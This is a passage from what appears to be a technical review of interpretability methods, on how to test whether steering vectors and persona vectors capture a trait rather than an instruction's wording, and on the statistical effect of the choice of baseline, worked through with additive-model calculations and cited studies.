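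Adding noise shows how the two kinds of hold-out differ. Suppose that each question contributes a deviation of squared length 12, which is the same under every wording, and that the vector and the test shift both average over the same number of questions. The cosines are then:

| The vector from five wordings compared with the shift from | 20 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| one of the five wordings, same questions | 0.80 | 0.78 |
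| one of the five wordings, new questions | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| a sixth wording, same questions | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| a sixth wording, new questions | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With 200 questions, it hardly matters whether the questions are new. The gap between old and new wordings is slightly larger than before because there is less noise to shrink it.

Language-model evaluation has the same statistical structure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt variants as separate random sources of variance, and averaging over more items does not reduce the variance from prompt variants. The large number of answers behind a persona vector can therefore mislead, because a thousand answers written under five instructions still sample only five wordings.

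The same work requires prompt variants to measure the same thing, with the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. "Flatter the user in one sentence" is a poor paraphrase of "Flatter the user" because it also changes the length of the answer. Replacing a single word changes too little to count as a new wording. The two sentences share most of their wording part, so the test is almost as weak as reusing the original.

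### Comparisons that vary one or the other

Stolfo and colleagues varied the question and compared Phi-3's activations at the last input token. For the instruction to answer in Urdu, two different questions with the instruction produced more similar activations than the same question with and without it. The instruction can therefore affect these activations more than the question does. The comparison can't show whether this effect comes from the request for Urdu or from its particular wording.

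Some evidence on both kinds of change comes from research on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for several cues, which are hints placed in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors for one cue had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 across question sets, while vectors for three different cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. The lower agreement across cues seems to fit the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence for a wording part. The cues were different hints, not paraphrases of one hint, and their vectors came from layers between 12 and 41. One of the vectors in the first group came from pooled question sets, which probably raised its agreement with the others. Each group also had an outlier that aligned with nothing else. The average cosine was 0.88 for difference-of-means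 vectors built for the cues at one common layer, so some of the lower agreement may have come from the layers or the method used to make the vectors.

*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses a better design. It studies a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into robot actions. It uses several families of templates that express the same concepts in different surface forms, and learns a direction for each concept separately from each family. It then measures how similar the directions are for the same concept under different templates, and for different concepts under the same template. If the directions mostly encoded the template, those sharing a template would be more alike, but those sharing a concept were much more alike. For steering vectors, the equivalent would be to write instructions for several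 traits in several fixed sentence patterns and check whether the vectors group by trait or by pattern.

### Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token comparison

The most detailed comparison of steering with prompting is the May 2026 paper by Heyman and Vandeputte. They keep the answer fixed and measure the shift Δᵢ that an instruction causes in the activations at each answer token i. This shift accumulates over all layers up to the one measured. To isolate one layer's contribution, they feed it the activations from the prompted run, but replace those at the instruction's tokens with activations from a run without the instruction. This removes the layer's direct access to the instruction, and they take the resulting change in its output as its contribution.

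Adding a constant vector would exactly reproduce the total effect if all the Δᵢ had the same direction and length. Their lengths clearly differ across tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte measured for sycophancy at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B and also saw for other traits and models. The strongest shifts tended to fall at sentence boundaries and at points where a sycophantic answer could diverge from an ordinary one. In some layers, the instruction had almost no direct effect except on the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen for persona steering was either the last one with a large contribution of its own or the one just after it.

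A cosine between averages can't detect this unevenness. Suppose a prompt shifts the activation at one token in five by 5 units along the steering vector and doesn't change the other four. The average shift is 1 unit, and its cosine with the steering vector is 1. But if a researcher tries to reproduce the prompt's effect by adding 1 unit at every token, the root-mean-square error is still √(20/25) = 0.89 times what it would be if they added nothing.

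Heyman and Vandeputte trained prompt steering replacement, which is fitted to imitate a prompt, on persona-trait data from Chen and colleagues' pipeline. Each trait has five instructions that promote it, five that suppress it, 20 training questions and 20 evaluation questions. Putting each promoting instruction before each training question gives 100 prompts. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and a judge model filters out answers that are incoherent or don't show the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned the settings on apathy and humour, then evaluated the method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

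The faithfulness test uses a *relative error*. At a given layer, if Δ is the prompt's effect and Δ̂ is the effect of the steering method on the same answer, then

relative error = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖ / ‖Δ‖.

An error of zero means that steering reproduces the prompted activations exactly, and an error of one means that the steered activations are as far from the prompted ones as unsteered activations are. Heyman and Vandeputte averaged this error over prompted answers to the evaluation questions. As a reference, they computed the same error between different instructions for the same trait, which they call equivalent prompts.

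In Llama-3.2-3B with the sycophancy trait, the version that steers at all layers and learns to match activations had the lowest error. From about layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted activations than those of equivalent prompts were to each other, which Heyman and Vandeputte found surprising. Constant vectors trained at all layers also came close. Methods that steer at a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, meaning their activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, but their errors fell below 1 in later layers. Other models and traits showed similar trends.

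### Is the fitted model closer than a paraphrase?

This test used new evaluation questions but almost certainly reused the training instructions. The paper describes one set of five promoting instructions per trait, and both training and the equivalent-prompts reference used all five. Heyman and Vandeputte don't say which instructions produced the prompted answers in the evaluation, but they mention no others.

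A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much this could matter. Let the shift under wording i be m + wᵢ, where m is common to all wordings and the deviations wᵢ are independent with mean zero and an expected squared length of W. The difference between the first shift and the mean of five that include it is

w₁ − (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)/5 = 0.8w₁ − 0.2(w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅),

with an expected squared length of 0.64W + 4 · 0.04W = 0.8W. If the mean covers five other wordings, nothing cancels and the result is W + W/5 = 1.2W. For two single wordings it is W + W = 2W.

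| What stands in for the shift from one wording | Squared distance | Distance, as a share of that between two single wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of five wordings, including this one | 0.8W | 0.63 |
| Mean of five other wordings | 1.2W | 0.77 |
| One other wording | 2W | 1 |

A plain average would therefore beat the equivalent-prompts yardstick by 37% if it included the tested wording and by 23% if it didn't. These percentages hold even if the wordings are similar, as long as they are all about equally similar to each other, because whatever they share is part of m.

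Training with squared error pushes the fitted model towards such an average, because the model receives only the question and the answer so far, not the instruction, yet has to match shifts from five different instructions. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the shifts compatible with its input. Since the instruction influenced the answer, the answer's words may also reveal which of the five was used, in which case reuse could help more than the table suggests.

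The result is still informative, because the fitted model has only one direction per layer and can't reproduce the average exactly. If its error relative to that average has squared length F and is unrelated to the wording deviations, its squared distance from a training wording is 0.8W + F. Beating a single equivalent prompt then means F is below 1.2W. So the imitation is good, with an error roughly the size of the differences between paraphrases, or smaller. This doesn't show that the model captures the trait more faithfully than a paraphrase does.

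A fairer test would train the steering vector on four of the instructions, evaluate it on the fifth, and use the mean shift from those four as the baseline. The vector and the baseline would then come from the same wordings. The baseline has an expected squared distance of 1.25W from the fifth shift. Repeating the test with each instruction left out in turn would need no new data.

Heyman and Vandeputte's behavioural results don't depend on comparing vectors with the activation shifts that prompts cause. The input contained no instruction when they measured how strongly steered answers showed a trait, so resembling a particular wording didn't directly raise a vector's score. At the same coherence as prompting, ordinary difference-of-means steering scored between 29 and 35 out of 100 on the three models. The all-layer replacement scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for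 prompting. It also beat prompting on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of two models. There it scored 0.87 and 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting.

It did worse on formatting instructions. In Phi-3, the same version followed 49% of them, compared with 73% for prompting. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the error in the activations, which suggests that the first assumption, of a single direction, fails for those types. The work also covers only single instructions, not full system prompts, which combine many.

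### Mapping the activations under one prompt to those under another

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ask how complicated the effect of a prompt is. They show a model the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and record the activation at the last token of the input. They look for one function that turns the activation under the first prompt into the activation under the second for every text or image. The experiments cover three language models, three models that also take images, and six datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 items each.

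They fit five classes of function, each of which includes the previous one:

- *Translation* adds the same vector to every activation.
- *Rigid transformation with uniform scaling* can also rotate or reflect the whole set of activations and stretch it equally in all directions.
- *Axis-wise scaling* can stretch each axis by a different factor after the rotation.
- *Affine transformation* allows any linear mixing of the coordinates, plus a shift.
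- *Nonlinear transformation* uses a small neural network with one hidden layer.

The best translation is the mean activation under B minus the mean under A. It is therefore a difference-of-means steering vector, with another question as the baseline. To score a function, Cheng and Kriegeskorte compute

R² = 1 − (squared error of the function) / (squared distance between the activations under A and B),

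summed over held-out items. In five-fold cross-validation, they fit the functions on four fifths of the items, test them on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every fifth has served as the test set. A more flexible function can get a lower score than a simple one if it fits accidents of the training items.

Translation explained the largest share of the change for all six groups of prompt pairs. It dominated in the early layers and remained substantial in the later ones, where the other classes added more. The affine class made the second-largest contribution. In the early layers, translation contributed less in OPT-2.7B than in the other two models. OPT-2.7B was the only pure language model of the three without instruction training.

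This supports the idea of steering with one vector, since much of a prompt's effect is the same for every input. But cross-validation over questions doesn't hold out the instruction's wording. The translation's share therefore includes the wording part of the shift, which is also stable across questions. In the additive example with a noise of 12 for each question, a translation would explain 6/18, or 33%, of the shift from one instruction. Without any trait part, it would still explain 5/17, or 29%.

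### Transfer to paraphrases and to other datasets

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested new wordings in one language model and one image model. They wrote three paraphrases of prompt B, fitted functions from the activations under A to those under a paraphrase on the training items, and evaluated these functions against the activations under the original B on held-out items. They used the score of functions fitted to the original B as the ceiling.

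For Llama-3-8B, with emotion as the target, the paraphrases came close to the ceiling in all but the earliest layers. For the image model LLaVA-OneVision, with artistic style as the target, they approached it mainly in the deeper layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that two paraphrases of an ordinary sentence, which differ in words and word order, have dissimilar activations in early layers that become more similar with depth. The wording part is therefore likely to be largest in early layers, so vectors from those layers most need testing on new wordings.

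Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded only prompt B, so whatever the source prompt A contributes is in both the fitted shift and the target shift. Suppose each prompt has a trait part with squared length 1 and a wording part with squared length 3, and the general instruction parts cancel because both prompts are questions. The shift from A to B then has a squared length of 8, and so does the shift from A to a paraphrase of B. The two shifts share the trait part of B and both parts of A, so their cosine is 5/8 ≈ 0.63. Replacing the paraphrase with a question about something else would still give 4/8 = 0.5. If the researchers had reworded A as well, the cosine for the paraphrase would be only 2/8 = 0.25.

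The R² score is less vulnerable than the cosine. With these numbers it would be 0.25 for the paraphrase and 0 for the unrelated question. But the zero depends on A and B making contributions of equal size. If A's contribution had three times the squared length of B's, the function for the unrelated question would score 0.5 just by removing A's contribution. The near-ceiling score in Llama-3-8B therefore shows that rewording B changes little compared with switching from A to B. It doesn't show how much of the shift that survives rewording concerns emotion and how much comes from no longer asking about the topic. Rewording both prompts and adding a third question as a control would separate the two.

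Held-out items can also vary in how much they differ from the items used for fitting. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the functions on one dataset and applied them to another, with the same pair of prompts. The functions kept a substantial part of their explanatory power, but the translation share often fell. The largest loss occurred in Llama-3-8B when functions fitted on short emotional stories were applied to passages in different writing styles, where translation explained much less in the deeper layers. Transfer in the other direction worked better. Tests on held-out items from the same dataset had not revealed this dependence. The same caution applies to persona vectors, because one pipeline generates both the training and the evaluation questions, and the two sets may resemble each other more than either resembles what users ask.

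### Replacing the activation

Explaining variance doesn't show that the explained part affects behaviour, since a large shift might be irrelevant to the answer. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model under prompt A, replaced the activation at the last input token in one layer with the output of a fitted function, and let the model continue. They used held-out items. As an upper reference, they inserted the actual activation from prompt B, leaving the rest of the input as it was under A.

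One measure was the geometry of the activations, meaning which items lie close together. Under the emotion prompt, for instance, stories with the same emotion should form clusters. Axis-wise scaling recovered some of this structure, and affine maps recovered nearly all of it. The nonlinear network did best, but it improved on the affine maps by less than they improved on axis-wise scaling. Translation could not have succeeded on this measure, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so its failure is not evidence against steering vectors.

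The generated answers are a fairer way to judge translation. The researchers checked whether each answer addressed the attribute that prompt B asks about and whether it named the right value. Even translation moved behaviour substantially towards that of prompt B, and each more flexible class moved it closer.

Sample outputs from LLaVA-OneVision illustrate how adding a single vector can change the type of answer without making it fit the image. When prompt A asked whether there were people in an image and prompt B asked how many, this translation turned most of the "yes" answers into suitable numbers. When prompt A instead asked for the capital of France, it changed "Paris" to "two" whatever the image showed. A rotation with uniform scaling gave the same count as the inserted prompt-B activation for five of the seven sample images, so the activation under the irrelevant question did contain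 information about the number of people.

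## Choosing what to subtract

Part of the activation shift that a prompt causes would appear with almost any instruction. This part remains when the questions and wordings are new, and only the choice of baseline can remove it. Researchers subtract one of four baselines: the same input without an instruction, the opposite instruction, an unrelated instruction of about the same length, or the mean over many other instructions.

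### No instruction

Subtracting the activations for the same question without an instruction cancels the question's contribution but leaves the trait, general instruction and wording parts, which have squared lengths of 1, 2 and 3 in the running example. Vectors for the same trait from different wordings then have a cosine of 0.5, and vectors for unrelated traits still have a cosine of 0.33.

A model without an instruction isn't in a neutral state. In *The Assistant Axis*, the activations of default answers lie at one end of the main direction along which roles differ, near roles such as consultant and analyst. Shifting from there to most other characters involves moving away from the default assistant, so the general instruction in a role-play prompt does more than lengthen the input.

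The default can also lie near one end of a single trait's range. The unsteered model in *PERSONA* already scored 93.5 for dependability, which left little room to raise it. Steering towards carelessness reached 4.80 out of 5. So telling the model to be dependable probably causes a much smaller shift from the default than telling it to be careless.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest how much a common starting point can contribute to the cosine between two shifts. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trains 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for a different trait, and subtracts the base model's activations from those of each version, averaged over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between the resulting vectors were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because each vector had a component along a common fine-tuning direction, with about 52% of the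 vector's length. That component alone adds about 0.52² = 0.27 to the cosine of any pair. These shifts come from training, not prompts, but the subtraction has the same form.

High repeatability doesn't rule out the general instruction part, because that part repeats too. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted vectors for six occupations by subtracting, for each question, the activations under the model's default prompt from those under a role prompt. Repeated extractions of the same role had average cosines between 0.91 and 0.98, even with fairly random sampling of the answers. Each extraction was also closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. This is a more useful test, because the general instruction part is in every role's vector and so can't produce that result. The wording of the role prompt still could, because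 the repeats varied the sampling but not the prompt.

### The opposite instruction

Suppose that a promoting instruction adds the trait part t and a suppressing one adds −t. Both also add the general instruction part g and a wording part of their own, so the difference between their shifts is

(t + g + w⁺) − (−t + g + w⁻) = 2t + w⁺ − w⁻.

Its squared length is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Two such vectors for one trait, made from four separate wordings, share only 2t and have a cosine of 4/10 = 0.4. Vectors for unrelated traits have a cosine of 0. The 0.4 is lower than the 0.5 from the no-instruction baseline but more informative, because all of it comes from the trait. If the vectors had no trait part, the cosine would fall to 0 here, but only to 0.4 with the no-instruction baseline.

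Cancelling g on one side of a comparison is enough, since a part adds to the inner product only if both vectors contain it. The cosine between this vector and an ordinary shift from a new wording, measured against no instruction, is 2/√(10 · 6) = 0.26, and for a shift from an unrelated trait it is 0. But if the tested instruction is the promoting one used to build the vector, the cosine rises to 5/√(10 · 6) = 0.65. It would still be 3/√(6 · 5) = 0.55 if neither vector had a trait part. Subtracting the opposite instruction therefore does not remove the need to hold out wordings, and it adds a second set of wordings to hold out.

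The calculation also assumes that the trait has a true opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues contrast "evil" with "harmless", but "harmless" is not the opposite of "evil", as "kind" might be. If the model is already harmless by default, the suppressing instruction may hardly change the trait. The difference is then t + w⁺ − w⁻, with a squared length of 7, and the cosine between two such vectors falls from 0.4 to 1/7 ≈ 0.14. The opposites of several traits may also resemble each other. Prompts that suppress malice and prompts that suppress hallucination could both describe a careful, helpful assistant, and whatever they share would be subtracted in both vectors, making them more similar.

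A contrast between opposites can also capture behaviours that neither label mentions. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations on safe answers from activations on the most unsafe ones. They split the differences into recurring directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions. Some of these directions concerned refusal, and removing them from the steering vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

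A researcher can check whether two instructions are opposites by measuring both against no instruction, but the sign of the cosine isn't a reliable guide. In the example, even exactly opposite traits give a positive cosine, (2 − 1)/6 = 0.17, because the shared g outweighs the opposed trait parts. The baseline for comparison is 0.33, the cosine for unrelated traits. For the same reason, the absence of negative cosines among the fine-tuned models is only weak evidence that their traits lack opposites. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* also reports stronger evidence. Of six factors that summarised how the traits varied together in behaviour, only empathy reappeared as an axis of variation in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

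The right baseline also depends on what the vector should represent. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) tests whether steering can strengthen sentiment in general, positive or negative. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gave a vector with a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones; the reversed vector had 0.21 and 0.72. To strengthen both kinds of sentiment, the paper proposes averaging over positive and negative sentences and subtracting the mean of neutral ones. In the additive model, that average cancels t and keeps what positive and negative sentences have in common, so it would be the wrong vector to compare with a prompt that asks for cheerfulness.

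Papers name these contrasts inconsistently. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* calls the positive-minus-negative vector unipolar, while Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, call the same subtraction bipolar and reserve "unipolar" for presence minus absence. Their example of absent sentiment is a sentence about how long a film lasts. They note that the absence reference is a collection of texts whose mean activation need not be zero. Subtracting the mean for sentences about running times therefore removes the effect of mentioning running times as well as the effect of lacking sentiment.

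### An unrelated instruction of the same length

Subtracting an unrelated instruction cancels g without requiring an opposite, but it brings that instruction's own trait and wording into the difference. The result is t + w − t′ − w′, with a squared length of 8. If each vector uses a different unrelated instruction as its baseline, two vectors for the same trait have a cosine of 1/8 = 0.13, and vectors for unrelated traits have a cosine of 0. If both use the same baseline, the cosines are 5/8 = 0.63 and 4/8 = 0.5. Reusing a single control prompt throughout a study can thus create more agreement between unrelated traits than the baseline with no instruction that it was meant to replace.

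Unrelated instructions can also affect the behaviour under study. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) includes a control in which an invented name stands for a rule to prefer list options that come earlier and have shorter names. The rule had nothing to do with the trait being tested, yet it moved the log-odds of the models' answers by −0.80 on average, far outside the ±0.10 range set in advance as no effect. Although this was a change in answers rather than activations, it is a reason to test a control prompt before subtracting it. The control's content can also affect the vector. At the last token of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's question about the capital of France, the model is about to answer "Paris", so a vector with this baseline probably includes a push away from that answer.

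Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, worked out three ways to generate uninformative prompts automatically. They were extending function vectors from demonstrations to instructions, so they needed a counterpart to the shuffled examples that Todd and colleagues had used. Their baselines match a real instruction in length and in how probable the model finds it:

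- *Equally probable tokens.* The procedure builds a string one token at a time. At each position, it looks for tokens whose log-probability, given the string so far, is within 0.1 of that of the real instruction's token at the same position. If there are none, it widens the margin in steps of 0.1. It then picks one of the candidates at random. For "Create an opposing term", one result was "Success bearings line example".
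- *Real text.* The procedure collects at least 100 openings of Wikipedia passages with the same number of tokens as the instruction, or nearly the same, and takes the one whose total log-probability is closest. One match for the same instruction was "In normal gas exchange".
- *Instructions for other tasks.* The selection works in the same way but draws on instructions written for the other tasks in the study, such as "Change to past state".

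Davidson and colleagues used these prompts to find the attention heads that carry task information, averaging over all three kinds, and didn't subtract them. But their explanation of how the baselines differ also applies to subtraction. An instruction for another task still conveys that there is a task, while random tokens and Wikipedia text do not. In the additive model, g then has two components, one for having extra text in the input and one for being told to do something. Subtracting Wikipedia text removes only the first. If each component has a squared length of 1, vectors for the same trait would then have a cosine of 2/8 = 0.25, and vectors for unrelated traits 1/8 = 0.13, provided that each vector had its own passage. Subtracting another instruction would remove both components.

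Automatic matching can choose an instruction that is too similar to the task. One task was to pick out the word of a different kind from a list, with instructions such as "Select the word that is not a noun". The supposedly unrelated matches included "Find the odd one out among these words". Subtracting that match would remove much of the task along with what is general to instructions, so a researcher should read the matched prompts before using them.

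### The mean over many instructions

Averaging the baseline over many other instructions keeps g in it but shrinks the contribution of each trait and wording. With 20 instructions, those contributions have a total squared length of 4/20 = 0.2, so the difference has a squared length of 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. If two vectors use the same 20 instructions as their baseline, their cosine is 1.2/4.2 = 0.29 when they share a trait and 0.2/4.2 = 0.05 when their traits are unrelated.

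| Baseline | What remains | Squared length | Cosine, same trait in new wordings | Cosine, unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | t + g + w | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Opposite instruction | 2t + w⁺ − w⁻ | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Unrelated instruction, different for each vector | t + w − t′ − w′ | 8 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Unrelated instruction, same for both vectors | t + w − t′ − w′ | 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
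| Mean over the same 20 other instructions | t + w − mean of 20 | 4.2 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The difference between the last two columns is the trait's share of the vector's squared length. It is largest for the opposite instruction, because subtracting that instruction doubles the trait part, which quadruples its squared length, while adding a second wording part only doubles the squared length due to wording. If a suppressing instruction had no effect on the trait, the difference would be 0.14, and the mean over many instructions would be the better choice.

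*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied this kind of baseline to stories instead of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, covering the same 100 topics for each emotion. Hollowell ran them through Gemma 2 27B, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171. This cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as their genre, mix of topics and Claude's general style.

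A second step, taken from the earlier study of Claude that Hollowell was replicating, removes further confounds. It finds the main directions that together explain half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, then deletes them from every emotion vector. In Gemma, this removed 18% of the vectors' variance. Deleting a direction is more drastic than subtracting a mean, because it also removes any part of an emotion that lies along that direction.

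The confound in a mean baseline is the choice of which emotions to average. Adding an emotion changes all the vectors. If most of the emotions are unpleasant, the mean is unpleasant too, and a story with no particular feeling will look slightly cheerful after the subtraction.

Including the target behaviour in the mean does no such harm. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for cases without matched counterexamples, which is to subtract the mean over the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behaviour. Let f be the share of such examples, m₊ their mean activation and m₀ the mean of the rest. Then

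m₊ − [f · m₊ + (1 − f) · m₀] = (1 − f)(m₊ − m₀).

The vector is shorter than if the researcher had subtracted only the other examples, but it points in the same direction. The greater risk is that the two groups differ in other ways. To cancel generic assistant behaviour in a medical vector, Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted activations on general instructions and answers from activations on questions about biomedical research. Any typical difference in format or length between the two datasets remains in the vector along with the medical content.

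### Tail subtraction and the best vector for steering

The no-instruction baseline leaves the general instruction part in the vector, which is a drawback in a comparison. For steering, it can still be the best choice, as Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* with a method they call tail subtraction. To make a model mention dogs, for example, they write a long prompt with an instruction to answer with a sentence about dogs, three example answers that do so, and a new question followed by the start of an answer: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would mention a dog. The baseline is the activation at the same token when the prompt contains only the tail, which is the final question and the unfinished answer.

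The full prompt and its tail had similar activations, with average cosines of 0.77 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues conclude that much of the activation before subtraction reflects the chat format, the question and the unfinished sentence rather than the target behaviour. The cosine between the activations of two unrelated prompts would be a useful baseline, because all activations in a layer may share a large component.

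They then built vectors from the full prompts in three ways: without subtracting anything, by subtracting negative prompts, and by subtracting the tails. The negative prompts have the same structure but neutral, factual or helpful content, so they are closer to an unrelated instruction than to an opposite one. An output counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The test questions contained no instruction and didn't mention the target, so this measure isn't circular. For vectors made by averaging, the success rates were:

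| Model | Nothing subtracted | Negative prompts subtracted | Tails subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction also came first in all three models, though by smaller margins, when Ye and colleagues used the leading principal component instead of the average. In Gemma, the rates were then 0.613, 0.769 and 0.862.

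These scores are all the best from a grid of layers and steering strengths, so they overstate how well a setting chosen in advance would do, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated some of their comparisons between source texts with settings chosen on separate questions, and the differences remained, but they didn't include tail subtraction in that check. Refusal and nonsense answers also each make up a quarter of the averages, though each is a single target, with 80 and 70 test questions respectively.

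Tail subtraction's advantage over negative prompts may have two causes, because it uses a different type of baseline and that baseline ends in exactly the same words as the full prompt. A negative prompt has its own unfinished answer, so its last words can differ from the full prompt's. Testing negative prompts that end in the same question and unfinished answer as the full prompt would separate the two effects.

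If x is the tail and p is everything before it, the tail-subtracted activation is h(p, x) − h(x), which is the definition of a prompt-induced shift. So the vector with the highest success rate is also the one most strongly guaranteed to agree with the prompt's effect.

The two results are compatible because steering and comparison use a vector for different purposes. Steering starts from a model with no instruction, so it is natural to add the shift from no instruction to instruction, and the part of that shift that any instruction would cause may even help. In a comparison with prompts, that part only inflates the agreement.

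A researcher doesn't have to use one vector for both purposes. If p′ is an unrelated or opposite instruction placed before the same tail, then

[h(p, x) − h(x)] − [h(p′, x) − h(x)] = h(p, x) − h(p′, x).

With one extra run for each tail, the researcher can therefore compute a second vector without the general instruction part and keep the first for steering.

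## Extracting the direction from different material

A steering vector extracted from instructions may match the shift that a new instruction causes simply because both come from instructions. Even paraphrases tend to reuse the same key words. A stricter test is to extract the vector from different material, such as worked examples or written answers, and compare it with the shift that an instruction causes.

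The additive example shows the benefit of using different material once we drop the assumption that two phrasings have completely separate wording parts. Suppose any two paraphrases share a third of their wording part, or 1 out of a squared length of 3. With the opposite instruction as the baseline, each vector has a squared length of 10. Two vectors from different paraphrases share 4 from the trait, 1 from the promoting wordings and 1 from the suppressing wordings, so their cosine is 6/10 = 0.6. Without any trait part, it would still be 2/6 = 0.33. A vector of the same length built from examples of the behaviour minus examples of its opposite shares only the trait part with an instruction vector, so their cosine is 4/10 = 0.4. This is lower than 0.6 but better evidence for a common trait, because it would be 0 without a trait part.

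### What the two sides still share

Using different source material rarely removes every overlap. The table compares five sources with the shift that an instruction causes, measured at the last token of the input.

| Vector from | Same questions? | Same chat template? | Same readout position? | Overlap through the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, read just before the answer | Usually | Yes | Yes | Both prompts prepare the same kind of answer |
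| Answer letters without an instruction | Usually | Yes | No, answer letter | The letters don't depend on the instruction |
| Answers written under the instruction, then processed without it | Usually | Yes | No, answer tokens | The answers may repeat the instruction's words |
| Stories or dialogues about a character | No | No | No, tokens of the story or dialogue | Only the definition of the trait |
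| A sparse-autoencoder feature chosen with the instruction | Yes, for the choice | Yes | Yes | None, but the instruction guides the choice |

The third row is not an independent source, though it is easy to mistake for one. If an instruction asks for a "cunning" character and the answers then use that word, a vector extracted from those answers partly reflects the instruction's wording. Answers written by people, or by a model that never saw the instruction, would avoid this.

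Worked examples overlap with instructions more subtly. An instruction to name capitals and a list of countries with their capitals both lead the model to name a city. The activations before the answer may therefore be similar because the model is about to name a city, even if it represents the task differently in each case.

As with new wordings, a high cosine means little unless the same two kinds of material give clearly lower cosines for different traits.

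A low cosine has more possible explanations. The trait part may be small, or the two kinds of material may elicit different versions of the trait. The readout positions may differ. The steering vector may have failed to capture the behaviour at all, which a researcher can check by steering with it. Sampling noise also limits the cosine. If r₁ is the cosine between two vectors from separate samples of the first material, and r₂ is the same for the second, then

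highest cosine to expect = √(r₁ · r₂).

With r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.6, even two materials with exactly the same underlying direction would only reach 0.73.

### Instructions and worked examples

Braun and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied everything else in the prompt. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, and extracted vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B chat, with 250 pairs of prompts per vector. Their seven prompt types cover every combination of an answer, an instruction and five worked examples, so three leave out the answer and four include it. The cosines between vectors from the same dataset were:

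| Prompt types compared | Readout position | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| The three without the answer | Last token of the prompt | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| The four with the answer | The answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Only those with the answer and an instruction, examples or both | The answer | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All seven | Either | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise explains little of this spread. Vectors from different samples of 200 or more pairs of the same prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99, although the samples partly overlapped.

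The lowest cosine, 0.07, must belong to a pair with different readout positions, because every pair with the same position had a cosine of at least 0.25. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that the model is computing the answer at the last token of the prompt, but computing what comes next at the answer token. So a low cosine between an answer-letter vector and the shift an instruction causes may have little to do with the behaviour.

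The strictest comparison in the table is between instructions and worked examples without the answer. The two vectors use the same questions and readout position but share no added text, and both subtract a prompt for the opposite behaviour. Their cosine was between 0.32 and 0.44, close to the 0.4 in the additive example, where all the agreement came from the trait. To attribute all of this agreement to the trait too, we would also need the cosine between an instruction vector for one behaviour and an example vector for another. That baseline may be above zero because all 36 datasets use the same question format.

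The additive model doesn't predict the shift from prompts that contain both an instruction and examples. The vector from these prompts had a cosine of no more than 0.44 with either the vector from instructions alone or the vector from examples alone. If it were the sum of those two vectors, at least one of the cosines would be 0.71 or more. The two kinds of material must therefore interact.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also measures how quickly each kind of vector converges as the number of pairs grows. With only an instruction, or an instruction and examples, ten pairs were enough for most datasets to give a vector whose cosine similarity with the full-set vector was above 0.95. With only the answer, most datasets needed about 100 pairs to exceed 0.9. Braun attributes the faster convergence to closer agreement between the individual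 activation differences. Some of that agreement comes from the part due to wording, which is in every difference, so faster convergence doesn't show that instructions capture the behaviour better.

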